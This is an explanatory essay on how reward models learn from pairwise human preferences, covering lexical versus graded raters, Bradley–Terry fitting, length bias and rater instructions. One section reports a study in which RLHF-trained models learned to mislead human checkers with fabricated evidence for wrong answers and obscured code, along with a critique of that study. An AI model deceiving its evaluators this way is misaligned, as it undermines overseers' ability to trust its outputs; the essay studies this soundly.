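With pairwise judgments, filtering can change the apparent trade-off. Suppose half of a group of raters are lexical and always notice errors, and the other half treat an error as canceling exactly 5 useful points. They compare a response with 3 useful points and no errors to one with 8 useful points and one error. The lexical raters always pick the first. The graded raters consider the two equal and choose at random, so 75 percent of all choices favor the first response.

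The developer then shows everyone the pair again and removes those who change their answer, which excludes half of the graded raters and none of the lexical ones. Two thirds of the remaining raters are lexical, and 83 percent of the remaining choices favor the error-free response. The filtered dataset therefore overstates how strongly the original group prioritized accuracy. Removing people whose choices form cycles would similarly exclude threshold raters for following their own rule.

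Developers can avoid this by checking raters on pairs where one response has clearly fewer errors and more useful points. Attentive raters should pick that response under all three rules, so a rater who often doesn't is probably careless or has misunderstood the task.

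## What does a single-score reward model learn from lexical judgments?

A reward model trained on a strictly lexical rater's choices learns an exchange rate between errors and useful points, even though the rater has none. This rate depends on how long training runs, how the responses in the dataset differ, and how often the rater misapplies their own rule. When a dataset combines choices from strictly lexical raters with different priorities, the model can rank responses in an order that most of the raters reject.

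### Does a lexical score exist?

In 1954, the economist Gerard Debreu showed that no score can represent a lexical order over two attributes that both vary continuously. Suppose that quality $q$ and quantity $n$ can each take any value from 0 to 1, and that some score $u(q,n)$ ranks every combination as a lexical rater would.

1. At any quality level, more quantity is better, so $u(q,1)$ is higher than $u(q,0)$. Each quality level therefore takes up an interval of scores.
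2. The lowest score at a higher quality level is above the highest score at a lower one, so these intervals never overlap.
3. Every interval contains a rational number (a fraction of two whole numbers), so each quality level has a rational number of its own.
4. Mathematicians can put all the rational numbers in a numbered list, but they can't do this for all the quality levels between 0 and 1. There are too few rational numbers, so the score can't exist.

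The proof doesn't apply to AI responses, because a text is a finite string of characters and all possible texts do fit in a numbered list. One could go down the list and give each text a score that puts it in the right place among the texts before it, since there is always room between two numbers. If errors and useful points are counts, a simple formula is enough:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points}}{\text{points}+1} - \text{errors}.$$

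The fraction is always below 1, so a response with an error scores below 0 no matter how many useful points it makes. Response A (no errors, 3 useful points) scores 0.75, while Response B (one error, 8 useful points) scores −0.11.

These scores cause a problem when a developer puts them into the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the gap between two scores into a probability. A scores 0.75 higher than the response with a million points, so the formula predicts that the rater picks A 68 percent of the time, but a lexical rater who sees the error always picks A. Multiplying every score by 10 raises the prediction to 99.9 percent. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that scaling up the rewards can bring the formula's predictions arbitrarily close to certainty. However, the rater's choices don't determine how much to scale the scores.

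### An error cost with no upper limit

Suppose that each useful point adds 1 to the score and each error subtracts $c$. In every pair, one response has no errors and the other has one error and 8 more useful points. The rater always picks the error-free response, so the training loss for each pair is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(c-8)}\right).$$

This is 0.127 when $c$ is 10 and 0.0009 when $c$ is 15. It keeps falling as $c$ grows, so no value of $c$ is best, and the error cost depends on when the developer stops training or how strongly they penalize large weights. The table assumes that $c$ starts at 0 and moves at each step by the slope of the loss. The penalty on large weights is $\frac{\lambda}{2}c^2$.

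| Training | Error cost, in useful points |
|---|---|
| 17 steps, no penalty | 10.1 |
| 1,000 steps, no penalty | 14.9 |
| 1 million steps, no penalty | 21.8 |
| Until it settles, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 10.2 |
| Until it settles, $\lambda = 0.0001$ | 14.5 |

All five models agree with the rater on every pair in the dataset. But if the flawed response has 12 more useful points instead of 8, the first and fourth models prefer it and the other three don't.

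Reward-model researchers know that the training loss can lack a minimum. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, penalize large scores for this reason. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) calls the convergence of predicted probabilities to 1 a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models, and uses a different penalty to keep the best solution finite. Such penalties make training more stable, but for a lexical rater the resulting exchange rate between quality and quantity reflects the developer's settings.

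The table holds the value of a useful point fixed, which is reasonable if the rater wavers between responses that differ only a little in quantity, because the model can infer the value of a point from that wavering. If the rater is perfectly consistent about quantity too, both weights grow without limit, but their ratio converges. With enough training, the smallest score gap between chosen and rejected responses becomes about the same for pairs that differ in errors as for pairs with equal errors. Suppose a useful point adds $a$ to the score, an error subtracts $c$, and responses with equal errors always differ by at least 2 points. If a response with one more error leads by at most 8 useful points, the smallest gaps are $c - 8a$ and $2a$, which are equal when $c = 10a$. The model therefore learns to weigh one error as heavily as 10 useful points, just above the largest lead in the data.

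Slips by the rater also keep the error penalty finite, but its size then depends on which pairs were compared and doesn't show how the rater weighs errors against other qualities. Suppose that a lexical rater picks the error-free response 95 percent of the time, whatever the other response's lead. The formula predicts 95 percent when the error-free response scores 2.94 points higher overall. The error penalty is therefore 10.94 if every flawed response leads by 8 points before the penalty, but 4.94 if every flawed response leads by 2.

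*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing responses that are fairly close in reward, so that the estimated reward gaps don't diverge. This is good advice for a graded rater, whose choices become uncertain near the switching point. But a lexical rater who notices every error always prefers the response with fewer errors, so no two responses with different numbers of errors are close enough to make the choice uncertain.

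### Beyond the pairs in the dataset

Because of the finite-range problem, a reward model can match every choice in the dataset and still favor longer responses with errors. For example, an error penalty of 10 fits all the choices at leads of up to 8 points, but with that penalty a response with one error and 15 useful points scores 5, while A scores 3.

How much this affects the language model depends partly on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Liu and colleagues write the training objective as the average reward minus $\tau$ times a measure of this drift. The solution is

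$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained one, and each gives the probability of writing response $y$ to prompt $x$. Suppose the starting model writes the longer response one twentieth as often as A. With $\tau = 1$, its 2-point advantage multiplies this ratio by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so A remains more common. With $\tau = 0.5$, the ratio grows by a factor of about 55, and the longer response becomes 2.7 times as common as A. A strong penalty can therefore keep the mistake rare, but it also slows down every improvement the developer wants.

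A neural reward model need not give the same reward for each extra point. It might learn to give little for points beyond the eighth, or to give more and more for each one. Choices where the lead is at most 8 points don't determine which of these it learns.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines a measure of this problem called connectivity. It is close to zero if two reward functions can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still differ substantially on the responses the developer will use them to score. In the example, two functions could agree at every lead up to 8 and give opposite answers at 12.

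They also measured connectivity on real data by training simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and testing them all on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity emphasize safety, and the models trained on them did worst. This is modest evidence that connectivity predicts how people would judge new responses, because there are only four datasets and another reward model supplied the test labels.

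Pukdee and colleagues also find that a reward model learns the order of responses more easily when their scores are far apart. The advice to compare close pairs has a different goal, because those pairs are needed to learn how much better one response is than another.

### Small risks of an error

A language model's responses vary, so training compares average rewards. If an error subtracts 100 points, raising the risk of an error by 1 percentage point lowers the average reward by 1 point. If the riskier way of responding also adds an average of 2 points for usefulness, training favors it.

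Penalties of 21, 100 and 5,000 per error all match a lexical rater's choices between finished texts with at most 20 useful points, but they lead training to accept very different risks of error.

| Error cost | Added risk that 2 more useful points can offset |
|---|---|
| 21 points | Up to 9.5% |
| 100 points | Up to 2% |
| 5,000 points | Up to 0.04% |

The lexical formula from the start of this section does no better. Going from 3 to 8 useful points raises its score by 0.139, so training would favor adding those 5 points even if they raised the risk of an error by almost 14 percentage points. Even when no number of useful points can make up for an error in a finished text, training on the score can still readily favor more useful points at a higher risk of error.

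This happens with any single score because averaging a score implies continuity. Continuity means that if an option ranks between a better one and a worse one, some lottery between those two ties with it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a person's choices between lotteries maximize the average of a single utility if the person can rank any two lotteries, the rankings never form a cycle, and the preferences satisfy continuity and independence. Independence means that mixing the same third option into two lotteries, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better.

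A rater who gives strict priority to the chance of an error violates only continuity. Melvin Hausner showed that without continuity, each lottery has a list of utilities instead of one. People compare the averages of the first utility, then of the second if the first are equal, and so on. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) extends this result to decisions made in sequence. Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how long the list has to be, so the paper describes a simple setting in which two utilities are enough.

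If outputs are ranked by the average number of errors first and the average number of useful points second, no number of useful points can justify the extra 1 percent risk. But a language model almost always has some risk of error, and two versions will hardly ever have exactly the same risk, so the number of useful points would almost never matter. A version with a 1.00 percent risk and 3 useful points would beat one with a 1.01 percent risk and 50. Many people who put accuracy first when they compare two finished texts would probably reject this ranking. Their pairwise judgments don't show how they feel about small risks, so a developer who trains on several ordered rewards also has to make an assumption about risk.

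### Strict raters in a mixed group

Most preference datasets combine many people's choices. Suppose that 70 percent of raters always put accuracy first and 30 percent always put length first. When one response is more accurate and the other is longer, 70 percent of the choices favor the accurate one. The Bradley–Terry formula fits this with a score gap of

$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} = \ln\frac{7}{3} \approx 0.85.$$

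Every rater has a strict priority, but a gap of 0.85 makes it look as if raters weighed accuracy against length and mildly preferred the accurate response.

Response pairs with a wide range of length differences could reveal the mixture. If the difference grows from 10 words to 1,000, the share of raters in the mixture who choose the accurate response stays at 70 percent, whereas graded raters would choose the longer response more often.

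*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying the mix of preferences in a varied group requires rankings of three or more responses, because pairwise choices alone aren't enough. For example, suppose half the raters in one group rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. In a second group, half rank them X, Z, Y and the other half Y, Z, X. Every pair splits evenly in both groups, but full rankings would show that the middle response is always Y in the first group and Z in the second. A dataset that records who made each choice could provide the same information if each rater judged all three pairs.

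Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a rater's priorities as hidden context, meaning anything that affects the rater's choices but isn't in the reward model's input. They prove that if raters compare every pair of responses equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average share of choices that a response wins against the others. This can give a different winner from majority voting.

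| Response | Errors | Useful points | Average share of choices won |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 3 | 70% |
| X | 1 | 10 | 77% |
| Y | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| Z | 3 | 6 | 10% |

In a group of raters where 70 percent put accuracy first and 30 percent put useful points first, the majority ranks the responses W, X, Y, Z and the minority ranks them X, Y, Z, W. W beats each of the others by 70 percent to 30, so it is what voting theorists call the Condorcet winner. But the fitted model gives X the highest score, because every rater prefers it to Y and Z. The model predicts that raters choose X over W about 57 percent of the time, although only 30 percent do.

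If the dataset contained only W and X, the reward model would score W higher. It doesn't because the dataset also includes two responses that everyone considers worse than X. The trade-off it learns between errors and useful points therefore depends on which other responses the language model happened to write.

Raters who understood this could also get the result they want by answering dishonestly. If the accuracy-first raters claimed to prefer Y and Z to X, X's average would fall to 30 percent and W would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, though raters would need to know a lot about the dataset to exploit it.

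The review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that the comparison with voting is imperfect. An election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write an unlimited number of responses, and the dataset changes as the model changes.

One remedy is to learn a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which some raters had favored helpful and honest responses and others had favored responses that didn't comply with harmful requests. Their method detected the conflict between the two goals without data on which goal each rater was following. It could similarly flag a response that some raters score high for coverage and others low for errors, but a wide range of scores wouldn't show whether the raters' priorities were strict.

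### When no single score fits

Strict raters who disagree, raters with thresholds, and raters who notice some errors more easily than others can all violate the Bradley–Terry formula. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training still produces the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with more weight on common pairs.

More data brings the model closer to this best approximation but can't remove the remaining error. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with two artificial datasets that had the same best-fitting scores, though only one fit the formula. With about 131,000 pairs, the models had learned the scores about equally well, but their predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points on the dataset that fit the formula and 6.6 on the other.

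They also say the formula is safe when, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two separate sources. If someone edits the rejected response to produce the chosen one, the two are not independent, so the formula may fit such pairs poorly. Yet edited pairs are among the best ways to isolate the effect of a single error.

A poor fit can also reverse a ranking on which the majorities all agree. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models raters who notice some differences more easily than others. The log-odds of their choices, which Bradley–Terry equates with the score gap, are

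$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that a careful rater would see, $\beta$ is how much attention the comparison gets, and $\eta$ covers influences such as a habit of picking the first response.

Xing's example has three responses, with A truly better than B and B better than C. In one version, 60 percent of choices favor A over B, 60 percent favor A over C, and 88 percent favor B over C. The majority favors the better response in every pair. But A wins 60 percent of its comparisons on average and B wins 64 percent, so the reward model ranks B first.

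Lexical raters could produce these percentages. Suppose response A has no errors, B has one and C has two. B and C are almost the same text, so C's extra error is easy to spot. A is written quite differently, which makes its advantage harder to see. The percentages above result if raters notice the difference in errors 20 percent of the time when A is in the pair and 76 percent of the time when they compare B with C, and guess when they don't notice. The model then scores B, which has an error, above A, which has none, although no rater was willing to accept an error.

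Many combinations of value, attention and habit predict the same choices, so choices alone can't separate them. More labels of the same kind don't fix this, and low attention also makes labels less informative. In Xing's model, a comparison that gets a tenth of the attention needs roughly 100 times as many labels to show which response is better.

Xing also tested whether any single score could explain votes on Chatbot Arena. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes between 32 AI models. Cyclic patterns, which no score can represent, made up 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5 percent in simulations where a score did exist. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. But the votes combine many people and prompts, and the result weakened when ties counted as half a win. This is fairly good evidence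 that a single score fits these votes closely but not exactly. The errors could still be large on the rare pairs where accuracy and length conflict sharply, since those pairs have little effect on the average.

RLHF can fail to select the Condorcet winner, but Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that it works well in practice because developers usually pay for only one label per pair of responses. They prove that if every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, and one response wins all its comparisons, the reward model ranks that response first.

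The theorem is about the labels in the dataset, which may not match what most raters want. In the example with four responses, if a randomly chosen rater labels each pair, W has a 70 percent chance of winning each of its three comparisons but only a 34 percent chance of winning all three. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts, so single labels on similar pairs may act much like repeated labels on one pair. In that case, the model would again rank responses by Borda count.

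Xiao and colleagues show that if the labels form a cycle among three responses, the reward model gives all three the same score. The threshold rater who ignores a one-error difference produced such a cycle among responses with 0, 1 and 2 errors and 3, 5 and 7 useful points, respectively. If a reward model gives these responses equal scores and subtracts a fixed amount per error, that amount must equal the value of exactly 2 useful points. Yet this rater gives one extra error no weight and wouldn't accept two extra errors for any number of useful points.

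When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend training only on the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks responses by how many others they beat, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the example with four responses, W beats three, X two, Y one and Z none, so the model ranks W first, as most raters do. But the 30 percent of raters who put useful points first no longer influence the scores. And because the majority labels are now perfectly consistent, the gaps between scores can again grow without limit, so the developer's settings determine the exchange rate.

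## How do raters' trade-offs show up in trained models?

Reward models learn raters' preference for longer responses and often exaggerate it. Language models trained with those reward models then write longer responses. Experiments provide causal evidence for both effects. The evidence that this training also makes responses less accurate is weaker, because it rests partly on inference and partly on a disputed study.

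### How much of the early gains came from length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained small Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions and treats the answer with more upvotes as preferred. RLCD has no human labels, because a language model wrote one reply when told to be helpful and another when told to be unhelpful.

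Training made responses longer on all three. To find how much of the reward increase came from length, the researchers sorted responses from before and after training into narrow length groups and measured the increase within each group. If the average reward rose by 1 point overall but by only 0.2 among responses of similar length, 20 percent of the gain came from something other than length.

| Dataset | Average length before training | After training | Share of reward gain not due to length |
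|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27.2% |

WebGPT's share is uncertain because few responses from before training were similar in length to those from after it. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, responses stayed shorter and the share rose to 15.1 percent. Stack's share may be high because its responses were already close to the length limit.

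This breakdown shows only a correlation, since longer responses may earn more reward for their extra content. To test the effect of length more directly, Singhal and colleagues dropped the reward model and rewarded responses only for approaching a target length. Language model judges rated the resulting models' responses above the starting model's in 56 percent of comparisons on WebGPT, 59 percent on Stack and 64 percent on RLCD. Training on the learned rewards gave 58, 58 and 63 percent.

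A reward for length alone was enough to produce nearly all the improvement that these judges detected. Any preference the judges themselves have for length can't fully explain this result. On WebGPT, the length-trained model's responses averaged only 118 tokens. Choosing the longest of eight responses from the starting model raised the average to 141 tokens, yet the judges preferred those only 48 percent of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

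### From a slight lean to a strong one

The labels show only a slight preference for longer responses. Always picking the longer response would match 55.7 percent of the labels on WebGPT, 59.6 percent on Stack and 63.1 percent on RLCD. But the reward models' scores depended heavily on length. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72 on WebGPT, where the labels had the weakest preference for length.

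The reward models seem to have exaggerated raters' preference for longer responses because they learned little else. They gave the two responses in most training pairs nearly equal scores. When they scored one much higher, it was usually the longer one, even if raters had preferred the shorter. A reward model can therefore give length far more weight than raters did because length is easier to learn than accuracy.

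Hu and colleagues found that, across 14 preference datasets, the chosen responses were generally longer than the rejected ones. They also had ten reward models score answers that GPT-4 had written when told to be concise, told to be detailed, or given neither instruction. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. But detailed answers also contain more information, and this comparison doesn't connect any model's scores to the labels it was trained on.

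Singhal and colleagues tested that connection by discarding pairs until, at any given difference in length, the longer response won as often as the shorter one. They then trained new reward models on the remaining pairs.

| Dataset | Correlation with length, original data | Balanced data | Accuracy, original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70.0% | 61.9% |
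| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80.0% | 73.1% |

On WebGPT and Stack, the correlation with length nearly disappeared, which is good evidence that the labels' bias toward longer replies had caused it. On RLCD it barely changed, perhaps because other features of the preferred replies correlate with length. Accuracy fell on all three datasets, and on WebGPT the balanced model was little better than guessing. Having fewer training pairs may explain some of the drop, but the original model had evidently relied on length for much of its accuracy.

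Changing the labels also shortened the trained language models' responses, but didn't reliably improve them. With the balanced Stack data, responses averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary training 57 percent of the time. With the balanced RLCD data, responses were also shorter, but the judges preferred them only 44 percent of the time.

### A short correct answer against a long wrong one

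*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models favor correct answers over well-presented ones. For each of about 1,300 prompts, it has a correct and a wrong response in each of three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with headings and other formatting. Pairing every correct response with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is easy if the correct response has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

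The hard comparisons resemble the far end of the switching-point test. On the chat prompts, the short correct responses average 40 tokens, while the detailed wrong ones average over 400. The benchmark always counts the correct response as better, so it tests reward models against a strict priority for correctness. A rater who makes graded trade-offs might reasonably disagree with some of its labels.

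In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. The clause raised the score 19 times as much as the error lowered it.

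The first results, from 2024, included these three models.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best average of nearly 40 models but did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons. SOLAR had the best hard score among the top 20, but seemingly because it favors plain responses rather than because it strictly prioritizes correctness. A model that ignored style would score about the same in all three columns, while SOLAR did worse on easy comparisons than on hard ones.

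The scores also help to separate errors that a reward model misses from errors that it detects but that style outweighs. By the same reasoning as for human raters, a normal score of 74.7 percent suggests that the Skywork model detects the error in about 49 percent of pairs and guesses on the rest. Suppose it always ranked the correct response first when it detected the error, and otherwise ranked by style. It would then get any pairs wrong in the hard comparisons that it got right because of style in the easy ones, so its easy and hard scores should add up to about 149 percent. They add up to only 135.6 percent, so style seems to have outweighed some errors that the model could detect when the styles matched, although errors may also be harder to detect when the styles differ.

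Because the benchmark changes style deliberately, it gives causal evidence about what raises a reward model's score, but it doesn't isolate length because the style changes combine length, detail and formatting. The evidence about trained language models is only correlational. Across four reward models, higher benchmark scores went with better math, code and safety results in the language models trained with them, but the correlation was moderate and could be due to chance (r = 0.55, p = 0.07).

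Researchers still use the benchmark, including in *AdaJudge* (2026), but the 2024 scores are a poor guide to current reward models.

### Do people share the automated judges' preferences?

Developers often use language models instead of human raters to label pairs and evaluate finished systems. Hu and colleagues tested whether desirability (such as correctness) and information mass, the two parts of their account, both affect GPT-4's votes.

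Researchers kept the amount of information roughly constant and asked GPT-4 to write answers that were biased, illogical, inconsistent, toxic or padded with unrelated details. When GPT-4 judged these against its ordinary answers, each kind won far less than half of its comparisons. The researchers also varied the amount of information without asking for any change in these other qualities, and GPT-4 preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones and ordinary ones to concise ones. Because these are experiments, they support causal conclusions about GPT-4's votes, although an instruction to be detailed may change more than the amount of information.

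Longer answers didn't always win more often. Answers averaging 146 words beat GPT-4's ordinary answers 21 percent of the time. The win rate rose to 71 percent at an average of 708 words, then fell to 67 percent at 913 words, although the longest answers contained the most information. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to the longest answers being less desirable, for example less consistent.

In a separate study, 25 people with expertise in language models judged some of the same comparisons. They preferred the detailed answers to the ordinary ones 62 percent of the time and the concise answers to the ordinary ones 11 percent of the time, compared with 66 and 16 percent for GPT-4. So at least these people, who aren't typical raters, share the preference for more information. The human study didn't include the biased or illogical answers, so it doesn't test the other half of the theory.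 Neither study measured how much correctness makes up for a loss of information, or the reverse.

### Why a reward for length can lower accuracy

The fall in precision that *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* measured in GPT-4o's biographies, from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 90.5 percent at around 500, understates how unreliable the added claims are. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the precision of the additional 400 words is

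$$\frac{5 \times 90.5 - 94.5}{4} = 89.5 \text{ percent}.$$

About 10.5 percent of the added claims are wrong, almost twice the rate in the 100-word version.

Whether the longer biography is better depends on how much a rater penalizes a wrong claim relative to the credit for a correct one. If each correct claim adds one point and each wrong one subtracts $c$ points, an added claim is worth $0.895 - 0.105c$ points on average, which is positive only if $c$ is below about 8.5. A rater who deducts 4 points per error prefers the longer biography, while one who deducts 12 prefers the shorter, as does a lexical rater who counts errors. But a reward for length increases with every added claim, right or wrong, so it keeps pushing the model to write more.

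The decline most likely happens because the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. When the researchers put a false statement in the first sentence, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before, so early errors weren't causing later ones. Making the preceding text longer didn't reduce accuracy either. But when GPT-4o wrote 200 words on each of two topics, such as a person's early life and career, its precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher than when it wrote 400 words on each topic separately.

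The researchers set the length by instruction, so their result is causal evidence that asking GPT-4o for more words lowers its precision. They didn't train a model on a reward for length, so we can only infer that such a reward lowers accuracy. That inference seems reasonable for factual writing, though a model could also earn the reward by repeating itself.

### More convincing without being more correct

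Training can also reward errors that raters miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, on questions about long passages and on programming problems. For the questions, they trained one model with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and another with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. They chose this method because people in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way.

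They then gave 35 people three minutes to check each answer and 10 students ten minutes to check each program.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

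Wen and colleagues found that training hardly changed the models' correctness, but afterwards they invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read.

The evaluators were asked only to judge correctness and earned more when they were right, so they probably missed errors rather than knowingly accepting them. Models trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

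In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these results and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. This doesn't refute the other two experiments, but the original percentages are now weak evidence about ordinary training. Raters do miss errors, so there is still an incentive to mislead them, but how often models learn to exploit this in training remains uncertain.

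### Does length correction remove useful content?

Developers can correct for length in the labels, in the reward or in the evaluation of the finished system. Balancing the pairs, as Singhal and colleagues did, corrects the labels. They also tried correcting the reward by replacing each reward $R$ with

$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{N}\right)s,$$

where $N$ is a length the developer doesn't want to exceed and $s$ is the typical spread of rewards. If $N$ is 200 tokens and $s$ is 1, every 20 extra tokens cost 0.1. On WebGPT and Stack, training with this penalty failed to raise the reward at all. On RLCD, it cut the average length from 94 to 72 tokens, but the judges preferred the new responses to those from ordinary training only 44 percent of the time.

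Evaluators often correct for length by using a length-controlled win rate. They fit a statistical model to a judge's votes, with one term for the length difference, then remove that term to estimate how often a system would win if both answers were the same length.

The main objection to this length correction is that it removes the value of useful content along with that of padding. In the running example, suppose there is no padding and every useful point takes 20 words, so Response A (no errors, 3 useful points) has 60 words and Response B (one error, 8 useful points) has 160. A rater who deducts 4 points per error prefers B. A statistical model that includes errors and length but not useful points would assign each word a twentieth of a point. Removing that credit leaves A at 0 and B at −4. The corrected scores reflect only errors, although the rater also cared about useful points. Extra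 content would still help a response that has more useful points per word than usual.

Hu and colleagues' data allow a rough test of the objection. People compared answers GPT-4 wrote under three instructions with its ordinary answers and, separately, with answers in the same 200-word length range.

| Instruction | Human votes, ordinary lengths | Human votes, similar lengths | Length-controlled win rate |
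|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |

Hu and colleagues criticize the length-controlled win rate for differing so much from human votes at ordinary lengths. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the correction is meant to estimate preferences at equal length. It comes much closer to the votes at similar lengths, which are a better benchmark, but it still overcorrects. At similar lengths, people preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers 59 percent of the time, but the corrected win rate for these answers is no higher than for ordinary ones. For concise answers by Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B, the corrected win rates are 26 and 31 percent, compared with 7 and 9 percent in human votes at similar lengths. This gap may be partly because two answers in the same length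 range can still differ by well over 100 words.

Comparing responses of similar length avoids the statistical adjustment and suggests that preference training does more than add length. When Hu and colleagues measured how much direct preference optimization improved three Tülu 2 models, about two thirds to five sixths of the gain in win rate remained at similar lengths. But responses also get little credit for covering more when they are compared at similar lengths. In the table, matching lengths lowers the human votes for the detailed, relevant and logical answers by 7.8 points. Those points could have come from padding that impressed people or from extra coverage they valued, and the votes can't be used to tell which.

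To remove only the padding, a developer has to measure useful content separately from length. Some reward models give separate scores for correctness and verbosity, but the correctness score may not measure correctness. Liu, Yao and colleagues found that Nemotron's correctness score clearly distinguished right from wrong responses only on safety prompts. On math and code, the scores for right and wrong responses overlapped heavily.

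## How can a priority order be put into instructions or rewards?

A developer who wants accuracy to take priority over coverage can tell raters to judge that way, or can score the two separately and apply the priority when combining the scores. Instructions are easy to write, but there is little evidence on how closely raters follow them. A rule applied to scores is easier to enforce, but if the priority is strict, a tiny error in the accuracy scores can decide the outcome.

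### Written rules for raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters received guidelines that usually put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. Helpfulness took priority when one response was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the request was high-stakes, such as one for medical or legal advice.

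In the running example, Response A has no errors and 3 useful points, while Response B has one error and 8 useful points. If B's error is a slightly wrong date and the 5 extra points make it much more helpful, the rater should pick B. If B had only one extra point, the rater should pick A. If B's error is a dangerous dosage, the rater should pick A no matter how many extra points B has.

So the rule is lexical for serious errors and high-stakes requests, and closer to graded for the rest. Under threshold priority, by contrast, any lead in useful points would decide the preference once the gap in accuracy was small. The guidelines also let each rater decide what "much" and "slightly" mean, so two raters can follow them and still trade accuracy against usefulness at different rates.

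A rater who follows this rule perfectly can still choose in cycles, as threshold raters can, because several slight losses of accuracy can add up to a serious one.

OpenAI used this priority order for its final evaluations. When it collected training data, it told raters to put helpfulness first, so the reward model never learned from choices that followed the truthfulness rule.

Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, gave raters a stricter, lexical rule. They study whether misleading hints make language models abandon correct answers, and they score the models with a program that checks each final answer. To audit the program, they had people with science or engineering degrees compare pairs of full responses. Raters had to put correctness first and consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the responses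 tied on correctness and on how they handled the hint. Raters could also declare a tie or say that both responses were bad.

The raters seem to have followed the rule. Over 1,500 judgments, they agreed with the program 94.9 percent of the time. The program ignores length and style, so raters who preferred a polished wrong answer to a plain correct one would have disagreed with it. The raters also called 36.5 percent of the pairs ties, which suggests they rarely used style to choose between equally correct responses, even though the rule allowed it.

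But these raters had the correct answer in front of them, so they didn't have to find errors. The audit didn't vary the length of responses while holding correctness fixed, and it collected only one judgment per pair. Agreement also fell to 88 percent on the two kinds of comparison in which raters had to weigh several responses from each model at once. The audit is good evidence that people can put correctness first when they are given the correct answer, but it provides little evidence about raters who have to check a page of claims themselves. Wu and Aji's experts rated long correct answers above short correct ones even when asked only about accuracy, so an instruction to ignore length may not be enough.

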